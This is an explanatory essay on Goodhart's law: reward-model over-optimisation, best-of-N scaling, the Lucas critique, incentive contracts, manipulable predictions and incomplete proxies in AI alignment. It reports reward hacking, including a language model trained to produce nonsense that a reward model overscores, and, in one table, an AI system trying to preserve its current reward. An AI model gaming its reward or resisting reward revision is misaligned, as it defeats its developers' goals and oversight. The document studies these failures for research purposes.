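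Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They had the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on the chat model's text. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were normally distributed.

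Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one they found scored a few points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In these reward models, this search method did not find the exploits described by the theorem, which achieve high average reward with little KL divergence.

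Later findings on ordinary text mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of the reward distribution closely follows a truncated normal curve, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

All these measurements are of P, but the theory of selection depends on the error and how it relates to V. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for P to be light-tailed when V and the error are both heavy-tailed, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang think this may well happen in practice. As an invented example, suppose a reward model's scores always lie between −5 and 5, and one answer in a million is so harmful that its V is −1,000. If that answer scores 5, its error is 1,005. The heavy tail doesn't show in the scores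 because it lies in the harm, which nobody has measured.

There is also indirect evidence against independence. Other researchers had seen V fall when they trained or selected too hard on small reward models. V should not fall with light tails and independent errors, so Kwa and colleagues infer that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad ones.

### Is the harmful regime the default?

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that the strong regime, by which they mean that further optimisation lowers V, is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems. They reason that a developer can avoid it only if the error has a thinner tail than V, which they think is unlikely because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can write V down, nobody can check the tails or find the breaking point in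 advance.

The theorems don't require the error to have a thinner tail than V. When V is normal, an independent normal error with twice its standard deviation has the thicker tail, yet selecting on P still beats choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that V grows without limit as selection gets harder if V has no upper bound and the error is independent, with a tail that falls faster than every exponential curve. Not knowing how heavy the tails are is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that they are heavy.

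The point about unconstrained dimensions is harder to dismiss because it is a claim about dependence. If the easiest ways to raise P also lower V, the strong regime does not require a heavy tail.

The best direct test comes from tasks where V is known. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada used mathematics and programming problems, so V was whether an answer was right. For each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, they took 10,000 answers, scored them with six reward models, and simulated picking the top-scoring answer from batches of different sizes.

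If scores are normally distributed, the effect of selecting harder depends on the average and spread of scores for right and wrong answers. A higher average for right answers makes selection helpful at first. But if wrong answers' scores vary more, the highest score in a large enough batch will belong to a wrong answer, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues found both conditions in about 71% of cases, so under the normal model most of their cases are in the strong regime, even though normal scores have light tails.

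Accuracy nevertheless kept improving over the whole set of problems. For the four reward models with tabulated results, it rose between batches of 32 and 8,192 answers, from 33.5% to 39.5% with the best model and from 31.5% to 34.3% with the weakest. This overall average hid losses on the problems where over-optimisation occurred, where accuracy with the best reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. The figures for the largest batches are less certain than the number of simulations suggests, because a batch of 8,192 uses most of the 10,000 answers and the result depends on the few top-scoring answers to each problem.

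The formula for the turning point explains how most cases can be headed for harm while average accuracy still rises. The number of answers at which wrong ones start to win is roughly

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

For one reward model on school mathematics, right answers averaged 1.2 points more than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.18. The formula gives a turning point of a little over 20 answers. For another reward model on harder problems, the averages differed by 6.4 points and the standard deviations were 6.48 and 6.93, which gives a turning point of around 10^44 answers. No search could reach that number, so the harmful limit that both models share is a practical concern only for the principal using the first.

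Harm is therefore plausibly the default under unlimited optimisation, but the case for this is much weaker at the amounts people actually apply. *Whether or Where?* (2026) distinguishes the question of which regime a reward model is in from the question of how many samples it takes for harm to begin.

### The case for the benign regime, and what would test it

Some errors are bounded, such as the error in a score on a forty-question test, which cannot exceed forty points. A ministry choosing among a few thousand schools never gets far enough into the tail of the distribution for the asymptotic results to apply. Reward models' scores on ordinary text look close to normally distributed, and in Yano and colleagues' data, searching through thousands of answers still helped on average.

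V may instead have the heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if V and an independent error both follow power laws and V's tail is heavier, the correlation between P and V among the top scorers approaches 1. In a field where a few projects are worth thousands of times as much as a typical one, an enormous score probably indicates an enormous V. Financial returns, which Kwa and colleagues cite as heavy-tailed, may be an example.

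Finding out which case applies to a proxy requires measuring V separately for the highest scorers and checking how the error varies with V. The test in *Whether or Where?* needs such labelled outcomes, whereas methods based on scores alone do not. These labels are easy to get when a program can check the answer, but hard or impossible to get for long-term harm or the quality of advice, which is where Maier and colleagues' warning is hardest to test.

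Estimating tail shape also takes many samples. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a standard estimator on a scale where zero means an exponential-type tail and positive numbers mean a heavy one. When the true value is zero, the estimator's standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of extreme observations. With 100 of them, an estimate of 0.2, which would indicate a power law, is only two standard errors from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 2,500 extreme observations, or 250,000 samples if only the top 1% count as extreme. Using more of the sample would also reduce the standard error, but *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that observations from the middle of the distribution bias the estimate.

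Even a precise estimate describes only the process that produced the sample. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to attack a reward model by searching for token sequences, including meaningless ones, that the reward model scored abnormally high. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The heavier tail came from the training, not from any change the researchers made to the reward. The training produced sequences with extreme scoring errors that ordinary samples would almost never have contained.

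## What changes when the agent responds to the measure it is paid on?

A principal who pays for a high score, or trains a system on it, changes what the agent does, and this can change the link between P and V that made the measure look useful. A principal who picks from a fixed set of options does not have this problem, because the selection rule does not change the options. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model, the training produced high-scoring nonsense that ordinary sampling would almost never have turned up.

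Suppose pupils learn more at schools whose libraries lend more books. A ministry that gives an award to the schools with the most loans last year will mostly pick good schools. If it announces that it will pay a pound for every loan next year, librarians can renew the same novels every week. Loans go up, but they are no longer a good measure of how much pupils read. The old data were accurate, but they came from schools that had no reason to inflate their loans.

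### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976, a year after Goodhart's footnote. Economists were testing proposed policies on large statistical models. They estimated the coefficients from past data, changed the policy in the model and simulated the result. Lucas objected that the coefficients summarise people's decisions, such as how much households spend or firms produce, and that these decisions depend partly on the policy people expect. If λ describes the policy and θ the coefficients, then θ is a function of λ. A simulation that changes λ and holds θ fixed can be badly wrong even if the model fitted the past perfectly.

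One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his version, a supplier sees the price of its product rise but cannot tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to produce more. This is the noisy-measure problem, with the price change specific to the product in place of V and the general price level in place of the error. The supplier therefore treats a share k of any unexpected price rise as specific to its product, where k comes from the same shrinkage formula as before.

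Suppose the standard deviation is 2% for the product's own price movement and 1% for the general price level. Then k is 0.8, and an economist would find that output responds strongly to inflation. If the government tries to exploit this with erratic bursts of inflation, and the standard deviation of the general price level rises to 4%, k falls to 0.2 and an inflation surprise of the same size has a quarter of the effect. A steady increase in inflation has no lasting effect on output, because suppliers come to expect it.

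Lucas assumes only that people do the best they can given what they expect, not that anyone cheats. Their response need not weaken the policy. He calculated that an investment tax credit might stimulate several times as much investment as a well-known estimate implied. He accepted that existing models forecast well a few quarters ahead, but denied that this success was evidence about the effects of new policies. To predict those effects, economists would need to know how θ depends on λ. Lucas thought they had some hope of estimating this if governments followed announced rules that people understood.

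### Baker's model

The Lucas critique does not address how strongly a principal should reward a measure that people will respond to. For a long time, economists could not work this out from their standard model of incentives either, because the model assumed that the principal could pay for the true objective directly. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) admits to "continuing embarrassment" that this model could not even express the problem in the title of Kerr's article, rewarding A while hoping for B.

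In 1992 the economist George Baker published a model that could. Its simplest version has four steps:

1. The principal offers a salary plus a payment of b for each unit of P. The number b is the incentive strength.
2. The agent sees the state of the world, which the principal does not. In each state, a unit of effort adds v to the true objective and p to the measure.
3. The agent chooses an amount of effort, a, at a personal cost of a²/2.
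4. The principal receives V = va and pays according to P = pa.

The agent's gain from effort is bpa − a²/2, which is largest at a = bp. The agent therefore works hardest when effort does most for the measure, and v plays no part in the decision. The surplus is the value produced minus the cost of the effort, va − a²/2. Putting in a = bp and averaging over the states, written E[ ], gives

surplus = b × E[vp] − b² × E[p²] / 2

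The derivative with respect to b is zero at the best incentive strength:

best b = E[vp] / E[p²]

surplus at the best b = E[vp]² / (2 × E[p²])

If the measure were perfect, p would equal v in every state. The best b would then be 1, and the surplus would be E[v²]/2.

Suppose a teacher is paid on test scores and faces two equally likely kinds of week. An hour of good teaching adds 1 to what pupils learn in either kind, so v = (1, 1). It adds 2 to the score if the week's topic is on the test and nothing if it isn't, so p = (2, 0). The measure is right on average, since the hour adds an average of 1 to the score, the same as it adds to learning. But the teacher knows which kind of week it is, and works only when the topic is on the test.

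Here E[vp] is 1 and E[p²] is 2, so the best b is 0.5. The surplus is then 0.25, half of the 0.5 that perfect measurement would allow. Stronger incentives make things worse:

| Incentive strength b | Average P | Average V | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

V never falls in this table, so the example is not over-optimisation as defined earlier. A ministry that checked real learning as well as test scores would see both improve with every increase in b. The loss comes from the teacher's effort, which in test weeks grows far beyond what the extra learning is worth and in other weeks stays at zero. If teachers can leave, the ministry bears this loss, because their total pay has to make up for the work.

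V does fall if some of the effort that raises the score is harmful. Suppose that in half the weeks the easiest way to raise the score is good teaching, with v = 1 and p = 1, and in the other half the easiest way is drilling that displaces real lessons, with v = −1 and p = 2. Then E[vp] = −0.5, so any positive b lowers V and the ministry should not pay for scores.

The trouble in the original example arises because the teacher knows the state. A teacher who could not tell the weeks apart would respond to the average p, which is 1. Setting b = 1 would then produce the ideal effort every week and the full surplus of 0.5. But when the measure is accurate, better information about the state helps, because the agent can put in effort where it is worth most.

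The ideal effort in each state is v, and when the agent chooses bp instead, the surplus lost is half the squared difference between them. The best b therefore minimizes the average squared difference, which makes it the slope of the least-squares line through the origin for predicting v from p. When v is always 1, the formula for the best b becomes m/(m² + s²), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of p. This is Brainard's rule for a policymaker with a target of 1.

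Baker's formula assumes that pay rises in a straight line with P. Gibbons explains that a bonus for passing a threshold can work very well in theory if the agent acts only once. If the agent works day after day and can see the running total, effort stops once the total passes the threshold. In an example Gibbons quotes, division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They delivered steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the company. A straight-line scheme removes the threshold but not the difference between p and v.

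### Noise and distortion

A measure can also be unreliable in ways the agent does not control. A teacher's class may do badly because of a flu outbreak or odd test questions. This noise does not affect what effort adds to P or V, so it does not change the effort that a given b produces. But it makes the teacher's pay uncertain, and a risk-averse teacher will want higher average pay in return.

In the standard model this risk premium is rb²σ²/2, where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If P is otherwise accurate, so that v and p are always 1, the best b is 1/(1 + rσ²). Adding the premium to Baker's model, and counting only the risk that comes from the noise, gives

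best b = E[vp] / (E[p²] + rσ²)

surplus at the best b = E[vp]² / (2 × (E[p²] + rσ²))

Feltham and Xie published a closely related result in 1994. Their agent divides effort among several tasks, an approach that Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, had made popular three years earlier, and the formulas for a single measure contain sums over tasks instead of averages over states. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the surplus in this model splits into three factors. In the notation used here they are

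surplus = E[v²]/2 × alignment × precision

alignment = E[vp]² / (E[v²] × E[p²])

precision = E[p²] / (E[p²] + rσ²)

E[v²]/2 is the surplus under perfect measurement. Alignment and precision both lie between 0 and 1. Alignment is 1 when p is proportional to v, even if p is much larger or smaller than v. If the ministry marks the same test out of 200 instead of 100, p doubles and the best b halves, but the surplus stays the same provided the noise scales up too. Lower alignment means more distortion. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) likewise describes a performance measure by two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk.

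The teacher example shows why the two need separate treatment. Let the accurate measure have p = (1, 1), let the distorted one have p = (2, 0) as before, and let rσ² be 1 whenever there is noise and the agent is risk-averse:

| Measure | Best b, risk-averse agent | Surplus | Best b, risk-neutral agent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no noise | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accurate, noisy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
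| Distorted, no noise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Distorted, noisy | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the risk-averse agent, the surplus is b − b² whether the measure is accurate but noisy or distorted but noiseless, so the best b is the same in both cases. A principal who tried different incentive strengths and recorded only the surplus could not tell whether the measure was noisy or distorted.

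When the agent needs no risk premium, the noisy but accurate measure works perfectly at full strength (b = 1), while the distorted measure is worth exactly as much as before. Gibbons suggests that risk aversion may matter less for a company supplying another company than for an employee. An AI system in ordinary reinforcement learning has no risk aversion because it maximises average reward, although noisy rewards slow its training. A principal whose agent is not risk-averse has one less reason to keep incentives weak and may be tempted to set b at 1, which would eliminate the whole surplus under the distorted measure.

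Firms often have to accept more distortion in a performance measure to reduce risk, or more risk to reduce distortion. A company can judge its chief executive by the share price, which reflects almost everything the executive does but also moves with the whole market, or by accounting profit, which is steadier. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) uses this case to explain that narrowing a measure to reduce risk often distorts incentives, for instance by making executives focus too much on the short term. In the table, a principal with a risk-averse agent would be indifferent between the accurate, noisy measure and the distorted, noiseless one. The principal should choose the distorted measure if the agent is more risk-averse than that, and the noisy one if the agent is less so.

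Economists usually test the noise part of the theory by checking whether firms offer weaker incentive pay in more uncertain environments. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds the evidence for this pattern unconvincing. One possible reason is that the best b in the formula also depends on alignment, so a comparison of two industries could mislead if the more uncertain one has less distorted measures.

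### Why correlation is a poor guide

Judging a measure by how closely it has tracked the true objective in the past is often sensible when the measure is used to choose among fixed options, since with normal distributions a higher correlation means a better choice. Gibbons, drawing on earlier work by Baker, calls judging a measure this way a persistent confusion when the measure will determine pay.

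Suppose the business cycle adds the same random amount to a division's profit, P, and to the value of the whole firm, V. Before the firm pays the manager for profit, the manager makes no extra effort, so the correlation between P and V is 1. Suppose also that the manager can raise P only by booking sales early, which adds nothing to V. The best b is then zero, but the past data don't show this because the manager had no reason to book sales early before being paid for profit.

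P can also be a perfect basis for pay when its correlation with V is close to zero. This happens if a unit of effort adds 1 to both P and V, P also contains a huge amount of unrelated noise, and the agent needs no risk premium. Whether P is a good basis for pay depends on how P and V respond to the agent's effort. To find that out, the principal has to introduce the incentive somewhere and measure V separately, or understand the agent's options well enough to predict the response.

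Knowing how much each kind of effort adds to P and V is not always enough to choose between measures. Budde considers an agent with two tasks, each of which makes the other easier, where only the first contributes to V. One measure records only the first task, while a broader measure records the sum of both and has twice the noise variance. The usual alignment index for the broader measure is only 0.5. But an agent rewarded for V itself would also do some of the second task, because it makes the first easier, and an index based on the agent's actual effort is 0.75. If the agent is sufficiently risk-averse, the principal does better with the broader measure even though it is distorted. The principal should therefore compare the effort the agent chooses with the effort the principal would want, and this comparison depends on the agent's costs as well as on the measure.

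### Predictions that people manipulate

Measures also change behaviour when nobody intends them as incentives. A lender that uses an algorithm to predict who will repay a loan only wants to sort applicants. But applicants want a favourable prediction, and some will work out how to get one.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models borrowers who respond to the formula that scores them. A statistician estimates a linear formula with several predictors from data on past borrowers, who had no reason to manipulate their data, and then publishes the formula. New borrowers alter their predictors, at a known cost, to raise their scores, but this does not make them any more likely to repay.

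Suppose each extra £1,000 in a savings account adds 2 points to the predicted score, and borrowers value each point at 1. A borrower can inflate the balance for a day by borrowing from relatives, and an increase of £1,000a costs the borrower 4a²/2. In general, with a slope of β and a cost of ca²/2, the borrower does best by setting a = β/c, which here is 0.5, or £500. This raises the score by β²/c, or 1 point, and costs the borrower β²/(2c), or 0.5. If the lender keeps using the original formula, every prediction is 1 point too high. Hennessy and Goodhart call this error Goodhart bias.

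With several predictors that are equally hard to manipulate, the bias is the sum of the squared slopes divided by c. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, penalises the squared slopes because a formula with large slopes may fit accidents in the old data. The penalty also reduces manipulation, although nobody designed it for that purpose. A related method, the lasso, penalises the absolute sizes of the slopes. Its penalty matches the bias when manipulation is nearly effortless up to some limit and very hard beyond it, because everyone then shifts each predictor by about the same amount. The term rσ² in the formula for the best b acts much like a ridge penalty, since it makes the principal put less weight on the measure than a simple fit would suggest.

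Hennessy and Goodhart recommend working out how people will respond and correcting for it, rather than relying on a penalty to remove the bias. In the savings example every borrower gains exactly 1 point, so the lender can leave the slope alone and lower the constant by 1. The predictions are then as accurate as they would have been without manipulation.

The correction is different when costs depend on the percentage by which someone inflates a figure, as may be the case for company accounts. People with larger true figures then inflate them by more, so the lender has to reduce the slope. Suppose the clean data give a slope of 0.75 and c is 1. People who face that slope inflate their figures by 75%. If the lender publishes a slope of 0.5 instead, they inflate by 50%, so each unit of the true figure adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the prediction, as it did in the clean data. Such a slope does not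 always exist.

For other kinds of cost, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure:

1. Take a candidate set of slopes.
2. Calculate how the people in the old data would have manipulated their predictors if they had faced those slopes, and alter the data accordingly.
3. Repeat for other candidates, and choose the slopes that predict outcomes best on the altered data.

The statistician applies Lucas's advice to prediction by estimating how behaviour depends on the rule instead of assuming that behaviour will stay the same. Publishing the rule makes the response easier to predict.

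Borrowers keep manipulating even when the lender's predictions are accurate. In the savings example, a borrower who refuses to manipulate avoids a cost of 0.5 but loses a full point, because the lender has already lowered everyone's score by 1. All the borrowers therefore keep incurring the 0.5 cost, even though the lender is not deceived. The lender does not bear these costs, so it penalizes the slopes less than a planner who also cared about borrowers would. Averaging different models reduces the waste. If one model gives savings a slope of 2 and another gives a slope of 2 to a different predictor that is equally costly to manipulate, the average has two slopes of 1. Because costs depend on squared slopes, each borrower's total cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

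In Baker's terms, this manipulation is effort with v = 0, so a principal who wanted only to motivate people would set the incentive at zero. The lender still needs a positive slope because honest differences in savings help identify reliable borrowers. Many real measures are used both to motivate people and to tell them apart. A school's test results may help parents choose a school while also changing how its teachers teach, and the best weight for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

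### When some people are better at gaming than others

The exact corrections require everyone to have the same, known costs. If some borrowers have rich relatives and others do not, a high balance may indicate good savings habits or good connections, and lowering the constant cannot separate the two. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this kind of problem, in which data become less informative as decisions depend on them more. Frankel and Kartik conclude that the decision-maker should commit in advance to using the data less than would seem best once the data arrive.

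A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Let borrowers' true reliability have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The lender sees reliability plus an amount of gaming equal to β times a personal knack for it, where β is the weight the lender puts on the data. The knack also has an average of 0, after the lender has corrected for the typical amount of gaming, and a variance of 1. It is unrelated to reliability. The average squared error of the lender's predictions is then

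(1 − β)² + β⁴

The term (1 − β)² is the error from ignoring real differences between borrowers, and β⁴ is the error from mistaking gaming for reliability. A lender that trusts the data fully (β = 1) has a total error of 1, the same as if it ignored the data (β = 0). The error is smallest, at about 0.29, when β is about 0.59.

The lender will find it hard to stick to a weight of 0.59. At that weight borrowers game the data fairly little, so once the applications are in, the lender could predict more accurately by raising the weight to 0.74. If borrowers foresee this, they game more from the start. Without a binding commitment, both sides come to expect a weight of about 0.68, and the error is 0.32, which is higher than if the lender could commit to 0.59.

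The main practical obstacle to all these corrections is finding out how hard it is for people to manipulate the measure. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimated incentives to manipulate and used them to build decision rules, which they tested in a large field experiment in Kenya. Their linear rules outperformed standard ones such as the lasso, and they report that the rules remain stable under manipulation even when fully public.

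## What happens when the proxy leaves out part of what is wanted?

A test that omits history can lead teachers to cut history lessons, even if luck doesn't affect the scores and nobody cheats. Economists and AI researchers model such a proxy by letting V depend on several dimensions, only some of which P records.

### Effort moves to the measured tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over whether to pay American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect creative thinking and spoken and written expression. A model with only one task cannot represent the opponents' argument.

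In a model with two tasks, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and thinking skills, which nothing measures. Suppose that for every extra hour on basic skills, the teacher spends s fewer hours on thinking skills. If the teacher is not averse to risk, the best incentive strength is

best b = v₁ − s × v₂

where v₁ is the value of an extra hour on basic skills and v₂ the value of an extra hour on thinking skills. The payment should equal what the ministry gains from the extra hour minus what it loses elsewhere.

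If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 an hour and s is zero, the best b is 1. If s is 0.5, the best b falls to 0.5. If s stays at 0.5 but thinking skills are worth three times as much as basic skills, the formula gives −0.5, so the ministry would want to penalise high scores. Teachers could easily lower the scores on purpose, so in practice the ministry should pay nothing for scores, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. s can be negative, because teaching one skill may make it easier to teach the other. If s is −0.5 and both kinds of teaching are again worth 1 an hour, the best b is 1.5.

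The same reasoning may explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the bonus would be easy to write into the contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that commercial construction contracts often include one. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, while homeowners have trouble measuring a builder's courtesy or attention to detail.

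Suppose a builder is willing to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how the homeowner divides them. The value to the homeowner is the number of hours spent on careful work multiplied by the number spent on speed, so an even split gives 4 × 4 = 16. If the homeowner offers even a small bonus for speed, the builder spends all eight hours on speed and the value falls to zero. A fixed wage is therefore best even if the builder does not mind risk.

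This result holds only under strong assumptions. The job has to be worthless without careful work, and the builder has to find an hour of effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. The builder must also do some work without a bonus. Weak incentives protect only the unmeasured work that an agent would do without a bonus, so they are less useful with an agent who would do nothing without one.

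An employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that, of two identical employees, one should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should do the rest. A school could pay one teacher for results in basic skills and give another a fixed salary to teach discussion and writing. Dividing tasks this way doesn't work for speed and care in the same piece of work, because the employer can't assign them to different people. The employer can also forbid competing activities, such as private business during working hours. Employees then give up less by spending time on unmeasured work, even though they aren't paid extra for it. In the model, employers use more of these rules where performance is harder to measure, which may explain some of the rigidity of bureaucracies.

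Some evidence from firms fits this account. Anderson and Schmittlein, whom Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, where they had trouble measuring each person's sales. In fast food, franchise holders keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives. A franchise holder owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has reason to protect it, which makes strong short-term incentives safer. These findings came before the model, so they do not test it.

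### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the reward functions people write for AI systems fall short of this for much the same reasons as contracts do:

| Why contracts have gaps | The parallel in AI rewards |
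|---|---|
| People cannot think of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects |
| Drafting more terms takes time and money | Specifying more of the reward takes engineering effort |
| A court could not verify some outcomes | Nobody knows how to make a system learn some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Developers plan to revise the reward |
| A party benefits from leaving something out | Designers withhold information on purpose, or a system tries to preserve its current reward |

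Some of these gaps are deliberate, so a longer list is not always better. Another reason to leave out a measurable task is that, in the multitask model, rewarding it can draw effort away from tasks that nobody can measure.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and social norms fill many of the gaps. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier AI safety research, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract covered only the boxes would still walk round the vase, because the mover might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed.

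Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix only this case. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors need urgently for trauma patients, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to those patients. Writing down all the norms that settle such cases would be as hard as writing a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose instead that designers build systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and penalize those actions. They think damages and lost reputation would be difficult to carry over to AI, but see this penalty as a closer parallel to guilt and shame.

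*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* places this framework among several that borrow from the economics of delegation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have the related aim of making training generalise across the requirements a proxy stands for, rather than fit one fixed proxy.

Predicted disapproval is still a proxy, though, because a community may condemn harmless things or overlook harms it cannot see. A system that can predict disapproval also will not necessarily act on the prediction. Language models have already learned a good deal about social norms from text, so getting them to give that knowledge enough weight in their decisions may now be harder than getting them to learn it.

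### How bad can an incomplete list be?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy. The principal cares about L attributes of the world, and the true objective V rises with each of them. The proxy P covers only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each one it covers. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. Having less of one attribute always leaves room for more of another. The agent gradually changes the world until P is as high as these limits allow.

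They prove (Theorem 1) that if this process settles at some final state, every unmeasured dimension is at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured dimension. That would raise P, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement. Suppose that no dimension can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which already uses all the resources. If the agent raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, the results are:

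| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because revenue and engagement start very low. Over-optimisation begins at P = 10, but V doesn't fall below its starting value until P passes 14, which is 99% of its maximum. From there, each small gain in revenue and engagement reduces diversity and well-being by at least seven times as much.

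Theorem 1 does not always imply harm. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which two dimensions, x and y, can add up to at most 5, the true objective V is x + 2y, and the proxy P is y. Maximizing P drives x to its lower bound, which also maximizes V, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same amount of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for every incomplete proxy to end with V at or below any chosen level, provided the lower bound of an unmeasured dimension is low enough. The condition is that, for every level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a V of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Moving the world far enough in any direction must then either exhaust the resources or push V below u. The result does not depend on how the agent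 optimises. Diminishing returns in every dimension are the main ingredient of a simpler condition that guarantees compactness.

The paper presents the recommendation system as a case of Theorem 2, but the example does not quite fit the theorem. The square of a number increases as the number falls below zero, so reducing diversity from 0 to −1 would use up resources instead of freeing them. With this proxy, V would end at 14.1 no matter how low the bounds were.

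A constraint from Neth shows the theorem better. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with V = x + y and P = x, and let the constraint be 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The final state depends on how low beauty can go:

| Lower bound of y | Final x | Final V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 |

Lowering the bound from 0 to −100 lets the agent give up 100 units of beauty to gain about 0.07 units of happiness. It makes this trade because P gives beauty no weight. Theorem 2 does not cover a proxy that includes every dimension but gives some of them slightly wrong weights.

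### Neth's objections

Neth complains that the compactness condition is too weak because it can hold without any harm, as in the top row of that table. With a lower bound of 0, an agent that starts at (2, 2) raises V from 4 to 4.25, so the principal ends slightly better off. Theorem 2 guarantees a disaster only if things can get bad enough, and an actual lower bound may prevent that.

Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every V that has a minimum. If V can never fall below some number m, then every state that satisfies the resource constraint has a V of at least m. The set of these states is unbounded, because the constraint alone does not stop dimensions from falling indefinitely, so the condition fails. Yet proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, Neth rescales x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking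 of any two states. An agent that starts at (3, 3) still lowers V from 0.998 to 0.986.

He proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where V is at its maximum, at least one unmeasured dimension is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmeasured dimension is above its lower bound at the start, and every possible state with that dimension at its lower bound is worse than the start.

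Combined with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that optimising P does not lead to the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it leads to a worse state than doing nothing would. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the agent starts, because the best state has x and y both at about 3.32. The best state without any beauty has a V of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where V is 6, but not at (2, 2), where V is 4.

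Neth defends Actual Balance with the example of a university department that counts publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for losing all significance. Actual Balance also requires much less of V than compactness does, since it needs only a ranking of states.

Actual Balance is still stricter than necessary. At the recommendation system's starting point, V is 16. If well-being fell to 0 but the other three dimensions were equal, V could reach 17.3, so losing well-being alone need not leave V below its starting value. The same is true of diversity. Actual Balance therefore fails, even though optimising the proxy does lower V, to 14.1. It would be enough to require that every state with all the unmeasured dimensions at their lower bounds is worse than the start, because the process ends in such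 a state by Theorem 1.

Both versions come close to assuming the conclusion, but a principal can use them to check a specific case. A ministry, for example, can ask whether any gain in test scores could make up for pupils losing everything the test omits. Probably none could, but a ministry is unlikely to push its schools that far. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and do not show how soon V starts to fall.

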